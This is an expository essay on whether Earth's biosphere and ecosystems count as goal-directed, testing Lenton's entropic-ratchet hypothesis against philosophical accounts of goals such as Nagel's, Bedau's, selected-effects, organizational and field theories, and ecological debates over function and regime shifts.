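None of these tests shows whether regulation has improved. Lenton predicts that if the entropic ratchet works, the productivity, diversity and stability of a biosphere will tend to rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Upheavals that begin inside the system should become rarer. If biospheres have no such tendency, internal upheavals of every size should stay about as common as before. To allow for anthropic bias, Lenton compares this with a model in which observers evolve only after about four very unlikely steps, which should be roughly evenly spaced in time.

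The record of innovation fits Lenton's prediction. Microbes acquired new ways of getting energy fastest early in life's history, especially between 3.5 and 3 billion years ago. The rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago brought few new kinds of metabolism. But innovation would also slow if there were only a limited number of useful reactions to discover, even if the biosphere were not becoming more stable. Donoghue and colleagues report that the genetic evidence for early innovation is compatible with more than one account of how biospheres evolve.

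The evidence for rarer upheavals is weaker. Lenton points out that swings in the carbon isotopes of limestone have generally become smaller since the last global glaciations, which suggests a steadier carbon cycle. Of the five largest mass extinctions, the first two may have resulted from the spread of land plants, while researchers attribute the last three to volcanoes or an impact from space. This fits a decline in internal upheavals, but five events, all within the latest 13 per cent or so of life's history, are too few to establish a trend. Global glaciations near both ends of the Proterozoic suggest that the planet was still unstable after more than three billion years of life, although Lenton notes that nobody knows whether their causes were internal.

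Other planets would provide a better test. Every star has a habitable zone, the range of distances at which a lifeless planet could have liquid water. The zone moves outwards as the star brightens, so a planet near the inner edge has usually been in the zone for a long time and will soon be too hot. If biospheres usually die young, Lenton expects inhabited planets to be spread evenly across the zone. If biospheres tend to stabilize themselves, more should survive until their planets are near the inner edge, and some might even keep their planets habitable after the edge has passed them.

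Inhabited planets would also cluster near the inner edge if life usually took a long time to begin. Lenton infers that life begins easily from its early appearance on the Earth, but anthropic bias affects this argument too. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) explains that if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, life here had to begin by roughly 3.6 billion years ago for anyone to be here now, so fossils 3.7 billion years old are hardly surprising. The paper nevertheless concludes that life probably starts quickly on planets like the Earth.

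Inhabited planets closer to their stars than the inner edge of the habitable zone would be the most telling discovery, because a slow start to life could not explain them. Astronomers have not confirmed life on any other planet, and they would also need to know where the inner edge lies for lifeless planets. Coy and colleagues' results suggest that this edge will be blurred, because lifeless planets that receive the same sunlight can freeze, overheat or stay temperate depending on how their continents move.

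## What makes a system goal-directed and not merely stable

Even if geologists could show that life steadies the Earth's temperature, it would not follow that the biosphere has a goal. The water in a bath also returns to its level, and nobody supposes that the bath is trying to keep it there. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what more a goal requires. Four simple cases help to compare their accounts:

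- A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it.
- In the water cycle, water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back in rivers. If the air takes up more vapour than usual, more rain falls, so the amount of water in the air soon returns to about what it was.
- A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warmer.
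- A bacterium looking for food swims in straight runs, with random turns between them. It turns less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards the source.

Most people would say that the bacterium has a goal and the ball does not. The water cycle and the thermostat are harder to classify.

### Feedback, recovery and plasticity

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave an account of goal-directed behaviour meant to cover both animals and machines. They required the behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for it, and to aim at some final condition. In the most clearly goal-directed kind, which they called teleological, negative feedback controls the behaviour, so the gap between the present state and the final one guides the correction. A target-seeking torpedo meets these conditions,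 but a clock does not, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition.

The ball fails at the first step because its energy comes from gravity and whoever pushed it. The water cycle also fails, because the Sun drives it and no signal about the right amount of vapour controls the rain. A thermostat with its heater passes, and so does the bacterium, which resembles the example in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" of an amoeba that follows a source without predicting where it will go next. The weak point is the idea of aiming at a goal. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admits that this is vague.

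Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of a goal that anyone could observe. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines the two main ones as follows:

- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes.
- A system shows recovery (Sommerhoff and Nagel called it "persistence") if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise have kept it from the outcome.

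Two signs of a goal-directed system are that it can reach the same end from different starting points and that it recovers from disturbances. A thermostat can bring a room to 20 °C from 5 or from 15, and it makes up for an open window. A bacterium can approach food from any side and get back on course after a current sweeps it away. But a ball in a bowl also reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim, whichever way someone pushes it. The water cycle shows both signs too, and Tugby, in *Teleology*, accepts that it "might well" be a goal-directed system. Nearly everything that settles into a steady state shows them, so these two signs alone would make almost every stable thing goal-directed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem.

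### Trying to exclude the ball

Nagel added a requirement to keep the ball out. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, so that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. In a shallow round bowl, the force that pulls the ball back is approximately:

force = −*mgx*/*R*

Here *m* is the ball's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity, *R* is the radius of the bowl's curve and *x* is the ball's distance from the centre. The laws of physics allow only one force for each value of *x*.

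Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and partly close its steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms, so the match between speed and arm position depends on how the engineer connected the parts. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain that Nagel accepted the homing torpedo as goal-directed for a similar reason. Several of its parts respond to one another to turn the rudder, whereas the ball has no such mechanism.

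It is less clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tried out several readings, mostly on pendulums, which settle at their lowest point much as the ball does:

| Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity and the temperature that changes the band's length are independent |
| At least two independent forces restore it | A steel pendulum hanging above a magnet passes |
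| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The body's control of water in the blood fails, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the blood and not to each other |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Most real regulators fail, because they match their response to the disturbance |
| The two are independent except for the match that the system itself creates | The ball passes, because breaking the bowl also ends the match |

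Nagel's example of a goal-directed system is the control of water in the blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, which keeps it at about 90 per cent water. A requirement for goal-directedness that excludes this system is too strict.

Making a stable system more complex does not make it goal-directed. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature of the band. This contraption has many independent variables and very indirect causes, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

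The best defence is to combine Nagel's requirement with the older one about energy and feedback. This excludes Bedau's pendulums because, unlike kidneys, governors and bacteria, none of them releases energy of its own in response to a signal that it is off target. Other cases remain unclear. A candle flame, for example, burns its own fuel and regains its height after a draught. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it is hard to say whether that heat counts as a signal without first deciding whether the flame has a goal.

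Lasting disturbances also help to separate regulators from things that merely settle. Suppose a bath receives 10 litres of water a minute and loses 1 litre a minute for each centimetre of depth. It settles at 10 centimetres. If the tap then supplies 12 litres a minute, the level rises to 12 centimetres and stays there. A ball in a bowl also comes to rest in a different place if someone tilts the bowl and holds it there. A thermostat, however, keeps a room near 20 °C whether it is 10 °C outside or freezing, as long as the heater is strong enough. The difference is one of degree, since even an engine with a Watt governor runs a little slower under a heavy load, but recovery during a lasting disturbance is still a more informative test than recovery after a brief one.

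### Goals that are never reached

Accounts based on behaviour have another difficulty, which Tugby calls the problem of failure. A cat crouching in front of a mousehole is trying to catch a mouse even if it receives no signal from one and never succeeds.

Having a mouse as its goal cannot simply mean that the cat would catch one that appeared. If the cat's owner offered it salmon as a mouse came out, the cat would ignore the mouse, although catching a mouse was its goal until then. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one were nearby, but it is not crouching there for cream. Adding "unless something interferes" to this definition would make it empty if interference just means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse.

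Tugby therefore explores the idea that having a goal is a real disposition of a system, which its behaviour reveals but does not define. Some philosophers say instead that the goal is whatever state the system represents internally. This account works well for a cat, but Tugby doubts that very simple goal-directed systems literally represent anything.

Identifying a system's goal is harder when nobody can experiment on it. If a planet has stayed between 10 and 30 °C, its temperature record would be the same whether its goal was to maintain a certain temperature, liquid water or a large amount of life, or whether it had no goal.

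### Whether anything benefits

Bedau concludes that a ball in a bowl is not goal-directed because its movement benefits nothing, not because it is too simple. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a ball in a bowl. This ball moves the same way, but its movement helps the animal stay upright, so it is part of a goal-directed system.

Bedau uses "benefit" to mean something that serves a thing's own interests, whatever anyone else wants from that thing. Water is good for a plant because a plant can flourish or wither. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but it cannot be better or worse off. On this view, the bacterium is goal-directed, but the ball and the water cycle are not. The thermostat is goal-directed only as part of a larger system that includes the people it keeps warm.

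Some things seem to pursue goals that benefit nobody. Tugby mentions Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that, because of how it was built, kills innocent people against its designer's intentions. Bedau could reply that the weapon's guidance system exists because such systems usually serve somebody's interests. That may be true, but it explains the weapon's goal by its history, not by any benefit it now provides.

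### What selection favoured

Selected-effects accounts define a trait's goal as the effect for which natural selection favoured it, which is also what makes the trait an adaptation. Ayala (1970) argued in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that biology cannot do without explanations of what traits are for.

The bacterium passes this test easily. It swims the way it does because ancestors that reached more food left more descendants. The ball and the water cycle fail because neither has a history of selection. The thermostat also fails, unless its designers' choices count as selection.

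These accounts deal well with failure and error. A diseased heart that can no longer pump properly still has the goal of pumping, because selection favoured hearts for pumping. Some bacteria swim towards indigestible chemicals that resemble food. Anyone who only watched them would conclude that reaching these chemicals was their goal, but their evolutionary history shows that they are mistaking the chemicals for food.

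New abilities are a harder case. Suppose a mutation lets a single bacterium follow a sugar that its ancestors ignored. It finds the sugar, recovers from disturbances and lives on the sugar, but selection has not yet had time to favour the ability. It would be strange to say that only its descendants have a goal when they do the same thing. Tugby notes that people who define goals by behaviour accept that even systems that arise by accident can have them.

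A defender can grant that the mutant is already pursuing sugar and deny only that finding sugar explains why it has the ability. This reasonably separates how a system behaves now from why it exists. But it means that a system can have a goal in the first sense without a selected effect. In the second sense, the biosphere has a goal only if some form of selection favoured its regulation, which brings back the dispute about survival and a population of one.

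### Parts that maintain one another

Organizational accounts do not depend on ancestry. Their central idea, according to Bich (2024), is that living systems are oriented above all towards maintaining their own conditions of existence. In a bacterium, the membrane holds the enzymes together, the enzymes help build the membrane, and swimming brings in food that supplies both. Each part helps produce or preserve the others, and the bacterium would fall apart if they stopped. Its goal is to keep this organization going, and finding food is one of the means.

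Matteo Mossio and Bich define the requirement precisely in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up in it, as a blood vessel channels blood. A system is closed in this sense if its constraints depend on one another and the system keeps producing them.

A thermostat fails because keeping the room warm does not help it survive. It would last about as long if the room froze. The ball fails because it does nothing to maintain the bowl. In the water cycle, each stage supplies the next, since rain fills the rivers and rivers fill the sea. But the cycle does not produce the sunlight or the slopes that keep the water moving, and over time rain wears the slopes down. It therefore fails the strict requirement, although it would meet a looser one for which a loop of causes was enough.

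García-Valdecasas (2021) objects that some chemical reactions also have the defining features of self-producing systems. In autocatalysis, the products of a reaction speed up the reaction that makes them, but nobody would say that the process has a purpose. Defenders can answer that chemicals can promote one another's production without producing any constraints. Mossio and Bich also allow that some nonliving self-maintaining systems might have a simple kind of goal. The answer about constraints is better because it gives a reason to treat autocatalysis differently from self-producing systems.

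Organisms also do things that do not keep them alive. A honeybee usually dies after it stings a mammal. The account could explain the sting as helping to maintain the colony, but it would then need a way to decide which whole matters. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, connect particular goals to the maintenance of the whole organism through a network of means and ends. They present this as an alternative to selected effects that still allows for error, since an action can fail to maintain the system that performs it.

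Organizational accounts, like the definition of an organism that Meynell and Lopez use, allow for a Gaia without rivals or offspring. But these accounts still require living things to maintain the conditions they depend on, not just change them.

### Guidance from a larger structure

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea call their account of goal-directedness field theory. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), they argue that guidance always comes from a larger structure, or field, that surrounds the thing it guides. By "field" they mean any physical structure that contains smaller things, and a field matters for goals when it can direct those things.

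For the bacterium, the field is the gradient of food in the water. The bacterium needs its receptors and motors, but only the gradient carries information about where the food is. If a current carries the bacterium away, the gradient is usually present in the new place too and can direct it back. This explains the recovery without supposing that a future goal acts on the present. One billiard ball striking another does not guide it in this way, because it acts only once and in one place.

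Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe an experiment with dung beetles, which roll balls of dung away from the pile in straight lines at night. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept their direction, but those fitted with shields that blocked the sky became disoriented. Their nervous systems were intact, but they needed the pattern outside them to steer.

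Babcock and McShea do not strictly define goal-directedness, but they regard recovery and plasticity as its hallmarks. They claim that, as far as anyone knows, a surrounding field explains both. They accept that a ball in a bowl is minimally goal-directed. They also mention the sloping bank of a lake, which directs rainfall back into the water, so parts of the water cycle qualify too. A thermostat gets its information about the room from the surrounding air and its setting from a person, whose intentions Babcock and McShea also count as fields.

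Babcock and McShea count a very wide range of things as fields. For example, they treat the mosquito population of the Alaskan Arctic as a field because caribou herds move towards places with fewer mosquitoes. At their summer peak, the mosquitoes can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou. To the objection that their theory is too permissive, Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a mechanism is just as broad and that goal-directedness comes in degrees. But a theory that counts the ball as goal-directed needs a measure of degree to separate goal-directed systems from merely stable ones.

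García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, sharpens this objection by distinguishing terminal processes from targeted ones. Terminal processes run down towards greater disorder, as the ball does when friction brings it to rest. Targeted processes use the same physical tendencies to keep a system from running down. Living things are targeted because they use energy to preserve their own organization. He argues that they generate their own sources of guidance, and so are directed towards themselves as well as towards things outside them.

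Babcock and McShea can accept part of this, because in their theory a field has to be outside the thing it guides but not outside the organism. Their example is a flatworm, in which an electrical pattern across the body guides the cells within it. The worm regrows its head and tail after researchers cut them off, but if the researchers alter the electrical pattern in the remaining tissue, it can grow a head at each end. When they cut it again, it regrows two heads, although its genes have not changed.

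This reply shows where a tissue's guidance comes from, but the worm still makes the field that guides its own parts. The bacterium raises a similar difficulty. The gradient indicates where the food is, but a mutant with the opposite response would use the same gradient to swim away, so something about the bacterium must make the food a target.

Field theory is particularly awkward for Gaia. The biosphere has no larger structure around it that could signal whether the Earth was too hot or too cold. Sunlight surrounds it, but does not weaken when the planet overheats. The loss of heat to space does steady the temperature, but if that were enough, even the lifeless Moon would have a minimal goal like the ball's. The biosphere fits the theory more naturally as a field that guides the organisms inside it, but then the organisms would be goal-directed and the biosphere would only guide them.

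### Goals as a matter of degree

The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead started with how we predict behaviour. We can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position on the board. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and usefully predict in this way has goals, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

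Saying that the ball wants to reach the bottom, or that water wants to return to the sea, adds nothing to what we already know about gravity. Describing a thermostat this way adds little more, because its wiring is so simple. But assuming that the bacterium seeks food can replace a long calculation about molecules. Dennett accepted that there is no sharp line between such cases.

One might object that this makes goals depend on the observer, since a physicist who could follow every molecule would have no use for the intentional stance. Dennett answered that the patterns are real whether or not anyone notices them, and that even this physicist would miss something by ignoring them. Bedau criticizes a related view, that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. He points out that there are surely undiscovered organisms with goals, and that caring about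 a marble in a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

Which systems count as goal-directed has changed as physics has improved. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel's observation that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel thought it an open question whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis. This history is a reason not to treat a system such as the Earth as goal-directed merely because much of its mechanism is still obscure.

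The biologist Michael Levin ranks systems by how far their goals, the states they work to bring about, extend in space and time. A bacterium deals with the concentration of nearby food over a short period. A person may work to help a distant country or people not yet born. The ball and the water cycle would rank at or near the bottom, because they do not work to bring about anything.

Reach is an incomplete measure. A cathedral's thermostat controls a much larger space than any bacterium does, but the bacterium can cope with a greater variety of problems. Defenders can reply that the size of a goal and the skill with which a system pursues it need separate measures. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* similarly separates far-sightedness from competence. It reports that almost every source it considered from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people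 intend, connects goals with the timescale of a system's actions.

Levin's measure also requires knowing which states a system works to bring about. The microbes that first released oxygen changed the air for over two billion years, but their effect on the planet was far greater than anything they aimed at. We can find a system's goal only by disturbing the system and seeing what it restores, as the researchers did with the flatworm.

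### Five tests for a disputed case

The accounts disagree about the thermostat and the water cycle, but each of them supplies something to look for:

1. **Recovery.** After a disturbance, does the system return to its earlier state or course? It is more telling if it also compensates for a disturbance that continues.
2. **Plasticity.** Does it reach the same end from different starting points, or by another route when the usual one is blocked?
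3. **Independent regulators.** Is there a part that responds to errors and that could, in principle, be disconnected while the rest of the system continued to run?
4. **A represented or selected target.** Can someone change the target without rebuilding the mechanism, as by turning a dial? If not, did selection favour the mechanism because it reached this state?
5. **Benefit to the whole.** Is the system itself better off when it reaches the state, or are only its parts or its users better off?

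| Test | Ball in a bowl | Water cycle | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | From a push, not a tilt | From brief changes | Yes | Yes |
| Plasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent regulators | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Represented or selected target | No | No | Yes, its setting | Yes, by selection |
| Benefit to the whole | No | No | Only to its users | Yes |

A thermostat passes every test except the last, so evidence that a system regulates itself towards a target is not by itself evidence that it does so for its own good.

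## Whether ecosystems and the biosphere meet the tests

Ecologists argued about whether nature forms goal-directed wholes long before Lovelock wrote about Gaia. Early in the twentieth century, the American botanist Frederic Clements compared a plant community to an organism. Weeds colonize bare ground, then shrubs and trees follow. Clements regarded the mature forest as the community's adult form. If fire destroyed the forest, the same sequence would restore it, much as a body heals a wound. A community that did this reliably would show recovery and plasticity.

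Another American botanist, Henry Gleason, replied that each species grows where its seeds land and conditions suit it. On his view, a forest is where the ranges of many species happen to overlap. Fossil pollen supports him. O'Neill (2001), in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, reports that as ice ages came and went, species responded to the climate separately rather than moving together as whole communities.

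In 1935 the British ecologist Arthur Tansley introduced the word "ecosystem" for a community of organisms and its physical surroundings. *The Holistic Features of Ecosystem Cybernetics* (Zhao, 2025) explains that Tansley considered an ecosystem a physical system and at most a "quasi-organism". Such a system might still regulate itself, as a thermostat does, if it had a mechanism for doing so.

### Whether ecosystems have a control system

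By the 1970s many ecologists believed that feedback did this. They took the idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Eugene Odum, who wrote the leading ecology textbook, described ecosystem stability as homeostasis.

In 1979 two physiologists, Engelberg and Boyarsky, argued that ecosystems are not control systems. Alcíbar (2003) sets out their case in *La metáfora cibernética y los ecosistemas*. Ecosystems may be stable, but physics and chemistry can explain that. A control system also needs signals, which can have effects far larger than the energy they carry. A faint current from a thermostat can start a powerful heater, and a trace of hormone can change what a whole organ does. But when a fox eats a rabbit, it mainly receives food, not a signal. Engelberg and Boyarsky accepted that predators and prey can regulate each other's numbers,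 but denied that any network of signals connects all the parts of an ecosystem.

Several ecologists replied in 1981, including Patten and Odum, whose *The Cybernetic Nature of Ecosystems* defended the idea that ecosystems control themselves. As Alcíbar explains their view, a primary network carries matter and energy through feeding and decay, while a secondary network of signals, such as scents and the chemicals plants use to suppress their neighbours, controls those flows. This control is diffuse and internal, so no single part acts as a thermostat.

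As an example of such signals, McNaughton and Coughenour described the ponderosa pine, whose resin releases scented compounds that attract female bark beetles. As they feed, the females turn chemicals from the bark into a pheromone that attracts or repels males depending on how crowded the beetles are. A tiny amount of scent therefore helps limit the number of insects eating the tree. Jordan described a butterfly that lays its eggs on only one kind of passionflower. He thought such an exclusive partnership was unlikely to be a coincidence and must involve feedback. Since partnerships between species are common, he argued, it is hard to deny that ecosystems have a network of information.

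The beetles show that small signals can have large effects in an ecosystem, but neither example supplies the missing network. Selection among beetles can explain why they avoid crowded trees, and neither they nor the butterflies respond to the condition of the forest as a whole. Similarly, thermostats in individual houses can keep every house on a street warm without regulating the street. Alcíbar, who sides with Patten and Odum, answers that decomposers connect all the other organisms by breaking down their remains. That connection is real, but it doesn't establish control, since the water cycle also connects rivers to the sea without controlling them.

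Odum's later position makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. According to Zhao, the 2005 edition of his textbook describes ecosystems as control systems that have feedback but no set point, and that do not tend towards any particular state. In one example, tiny parasites kill plant-eating insects in a grassland, so more grass survives and photosynthesis increases. A small flow of energy has altered a much larger one, but nothing holds photosynthesis at a target level.

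*The Reality of Constraint and the Illusion of Control in Ecological Networks* (2025) also finds no central controller, but argues that the network as a whole regulates itself by constraining its members. It compares a plankton food web of 21 groups and 69 links with 500 random networks of the same size. The real food web differed markedly in how often groups limited themselves and how often certain small patterns of links occurred. This is good evidence that food webs have structure, but who can eat whom would produce some structure even if nothing regulated the whole.

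An ecosystem's recovery may come from outside it. O'Neill points out that a patch of forest surrounded by more forest behaves differently from the same patch in isolation, because seeds and animals arrive from outside. Many animals also range far beyond the boundaries that ecologists draw. For a small area, they can even calculate that it supports half of a top predator.

### What nitrogen fixers do for a lake

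Ecologists often say that a species has a function in its ecosystem, which seems to imply that the ecosystem has a goal that the species serves. Philosophers have developed four main accounts of such functions, and only some imply this. A useful example for comparing them is a lake where usable nitrogen is scarce and certain bacteria make more of it from nitrogen gas.

*Functions in Ecosystem Ecology* (Odenbaugh 2019) defends the least demanding account, adapted from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A species has a function if what it does helps explain something the ecosystem can do. Fixing nitrogen is the bacteria's function relative to the lake's capacity to support so many algae, because it helps explain that capacity. Lightning, which accounts for around 5 to 8 per cent of nitrogen fixation, can have the same function. The account does not require the lake to have a goal, and it could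 apply equally well to harmful capacities, such as a lake's capacity to kill its fish.

Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani applied the organizational account to ecology in 2014. On their view, bacteria in a lake have a function if they channel matter and energy in a way that helps maintain the ecosystem and the ecosystem maintains them in return. The bacteria supply nitrogen to algae, animals eat the algae, and decomposers release phosphorus that the bacteria need. If enough of these dependencies form a closed loop, the lake has the goal, in the organizational sense, of maintaining itself.

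Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, restate an account they proposed in 2017. The bacteria have a function if their presence makes the lake's ecosystem more likely to persist than alternative ecosystems that could also maintain themselves there for a time, even if the bacteria have not yet made any difference. In Samoa, for example, two species of flying fox and several birds spread the seeds of forest trees. When cyclones struck in the early 1990s, one flying fox species lost 90 per cent of its population and the other less than 10 per cent, and species that had previously spread fewer seeds continued to disperse them. Dussault and Bouchard would say that these species already had a function before the storms.

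Their account makes persistence the standard for judging contributions, but does not imply that the ecosystem works towards it. A boulder that stops a bank from collapsing may help a lake last without giving the lake a goal.

The philosopher Justin Garson bases functions on selection, which he defines broadly enough to include some things being kept longer than others. Dussault and Bouchard argue that in ecology this would mean that bacteria in a lake have a function if they are there partly because their past presence helped the lake's ecosystem outlast the alternatives. This gives the ecosystem a kind of goal, since the benefit it gets from the bacteria helps explain why they are there.

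Garson adds the condition that the things undergoing selection must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using the same resources. Without this condition, pebbles could have functions just because hard ones erode slowly. Two separate lakes fail the condition because neither takes resources from the other. Competing patches within one ecosystem might meet it, but Dussault and Bouchard report that nobody has given a concrete example. Defenders of ecosystem selection usually describe one ecosystem replacing another, as when flowering plants displaced older kinds of forest. But those replacements may have happened one species at a time, as Gleason would have expected.

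The accounts also disagree about bacteria that cannot maintain themselves in the lake and survive there only because a stream keeps bringing more:

| Basis of the function | Do bacteria from the stream have one? | Does the account imply a goal of the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a capacity of the lake | Yes | No |
| Mutual maintenance | No, because the lake does not maintain them | Yes, self-maintenance |
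| Making the ecosystem likelier to persist | Yes, if they do so | No |
| Selection in Garson's broad sense | No, because their benefit to the lake is not why they are there | Yes |

*Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology* (Odenbaugh 2018) argues against the more demanding accounts of function on the grounds that ecologists rarely gather the evidence these accounts need. Ecologists seldom show that an ecosystem's parts maintain one another in a closed loop, or measure how likely an ecosystem is to persist. This is a strong reason to think that most of them mean something more modest by "function". Some ecosystems may still meet the higher standards, and researchers could look for evidence by, for example, removing the nitrogen fixers from some lakes and seeing how long each community lasts. Until they do such work, ordinary talk of functions is not evidence that ecosystems have goals.

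The modest account has the opposite weakness, because it allows too many functions. In a nutrient-rich lake, algae can form mats that shade the plants below, and microbes that decompose the dead algae can use up the oxygen and kill fish. These activities explain what happens to the lake, yet ecologists do not call them functions. Morrow's *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions* proposes counting only activities that a species can carry out in every ecosystem state that ecologists consider relevant. Algae photosynthesize in both clear and murky lakes but form mats only where nutrients are plentiful, so only photosynthesis counts as a function. Similarly, browsing is a function of deer, but overbrowsing is not.

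Morrow's proposal fits how ecologists speak, including about harmful species. Nitrogen fixers that people introduced to Hawai'i have altered its forests, but fixing nitrogen is still their function. However, the proposal makes functions depend partly on which states ecologists find relevant. No account can avoid such choices entirely, because ecosystems have open boundaries. If a bird visits an island only after storms and brings seeds that help the forest regrow, ecologists may include it or leave it out depending on what they want to explain. This flexibility is acceptable when functions are tools for explanation, but it makes them a poor guide to whether the forest itself has a goal.

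### When a clear lake turns murky

In ecology, a regime shift is a sudden change in an ecosystem from one lasting state to another. One can begin when fertilizer washes into a clear lake. Algae multiply and block the light, plants on the bottom die, and the bare mud releases nutrients that feed more algae.

A simplified example shows why the change is hard to reverse. Let *x* be the amount of nutrients in the water and *i* the amount that washes in each year, and suppose that the lake loses nutrients at a yearly rate equal to *x*. If *x* rises above 3, the plants die and the mud adds another 2 units a year. If it falls below 3, they grow back and the mud stops adding nutrients:

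rate of change of *x* in a clear lake = *i* − *x*

rate of change of *x* in a murky lake = *i* + 2 − *x*

When *i* is 2, the lake can settle at either 2 (clear) or 4 (murky). A clear lake raised to 2.8 by a storm returns to 2, and a murky lake lowered to 3.2 by a clean-up returns to 4. Raising *i* to 3.5 removes the clear state, and the lake settles at 5.5. Cutting *i* back to 2 then leaves the water murky, at 4, and the lake clears only if *i* falls below 1.

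The clear and murky states both resist disturbance, so recovery cannot show that clear water is the lake's goal. The accounts of function do not settle the matter either, because once the murky ecosystem maintains itself, bacteria that feed its algae help it persist, just as other species helped the clear one. Morrow also objects that the organizational account has trouble with species that are causing a regime shift. For example, people brought earthworms to parts of North America that had no native ones, and the worms are transforming the forests there by eating leaf litter. On the organizational account, eating litter would become a function only after the forest had settled into its new state.

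It is unclear whether the murky lake is the old ecosystem in an altered form or a new one. O'Neill notes that if species define an ecosystem, the old one has died and a new one has replaced it, but if its location and processes define it, the old one has survived. Defining ecosystems by their species also has the odd result that Arctic tundra is more stable than rainforest, because so few species can live in tundra that the same ones are likely to return.

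People who call a murky lake unhealthy may be judging it by what they want from lakes. Morrow thinks human preferences supply part of such judgments. A similar problem arises with a flatworm that regrows two heads after researchers alter its electrical pattern, because it now restores an abnormal form. But most lakes have neither a setting that someone chose, as a thermostat does, nor an evolutionary history like the one that explains why one head is normal for a flatworm.

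### The verdict on the biosphere

The biosphere is in some ways a better candidate than a lake. Almost no matter enters it from outside and no organisms arrive to help it recover, so it has to rely on its own processes. But it has had only one history, and nobody can experiment on it. Applying the five tests to the evidence from geology and biology gives a mixed result:

| Test | Result | Main evidence |
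|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Partial | Temperature swings stop growing over periods of about 4,000 to 400,000 years, but grow again over longer ones |
| Plasticity | Partial | The climate has recovered from global ice and from rapid warming, but not always to the same state |
| Independent regulators | For some variables | Nitrogen fixers help to keep the ocean's nitrogen in proportion to its phosphorus |
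| Represented or selected target | None known | Nothing stores a setting, and nobody has shown that selection favoured one |
| Benefit to the whole | Doubtful | Organisms benefit from a habitable planet, but it is unclear that the biosphere itself can be better or worse off |

On accounts that require only recovery and plasticity, the biosphere is weakly goal-directed, but so are the water cycle and a ball in a bowl. Rock weathering is a slightly stronger case because it keeps offsetting part of a lasting disturbance, the Sun's brightening, but it would do this on a lifeless planet too. Since Gaia includes the non-living processes that life interacts with, it can pass these tests even if life contributes little.

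Life does better when Nagel's requirement of independent parts is combined with the older one about energy and feedback. Nitrogen-fixing microbes use energy they obtain themselves, and they spread where usable nitrogen is short. If they all vanished, currents and photosynthesis would continue for a while, so they are separable from the rest of the system, roughly as a governor is separable from its engine. The microbes therefore regulate one quantity in the ocean, usable nitrogen, but they do not regulate the whole planet.

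The biosphere fails the selected-effects account as biologists usually understand it, because it has no history of selection among reproducing biospheres. It also fails Garson's broader version, because a single biosphere has nothing to compete with. Even a thousand biospheres on separate planets would fail his condition, since, like pebbles on a beach, none of them uses resources that another needs. A thousand biospheres could pass Hermida and Okasha's test, but a single one could not.

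Sequential selection could avoid this problem if it were enough like trial-and-error learning, which Garson also accepts can give an animal's behaviours functions. The two are similar in that a planet passes through unstable arrangements until it reaches a stable one, much as an animal tries behaviours until one works. But an animal keeps a repertoire of behaviours that compete for use, while each arrangement of the biosphere largely replaces the one before. The comparison would be closer if geologists could show that earlier arrangements survived in refuges and later competed with new ones.

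On Bedau's account, the test is whether the regulation benefits anything. It clearly benefits many organisms, but the biosphere, like a thermostat, may have no interests of its own. An interest that belongs to the whole is hard to find. Oxygen, for example, harmed early microbes and benefited animals, but weighing the harm against the benefit would measure the welfare of organisms rather than of the biosphere.

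Field theory fits the biosphere poorly because no larger structure guides it. Dennett's approach gives a clearer reason for doubt. Treating the biosphere as if it wanted good conditions for life suggests that the planet should be close to its most productive state, but Tyrrell's evidence suggests that it isn't. A weathering equation also predicts the climate's behaviour better than assuming the biosphere wants such conditions. Levin's measure cannot be used until someone identifies a state that the biosphere works to restore.

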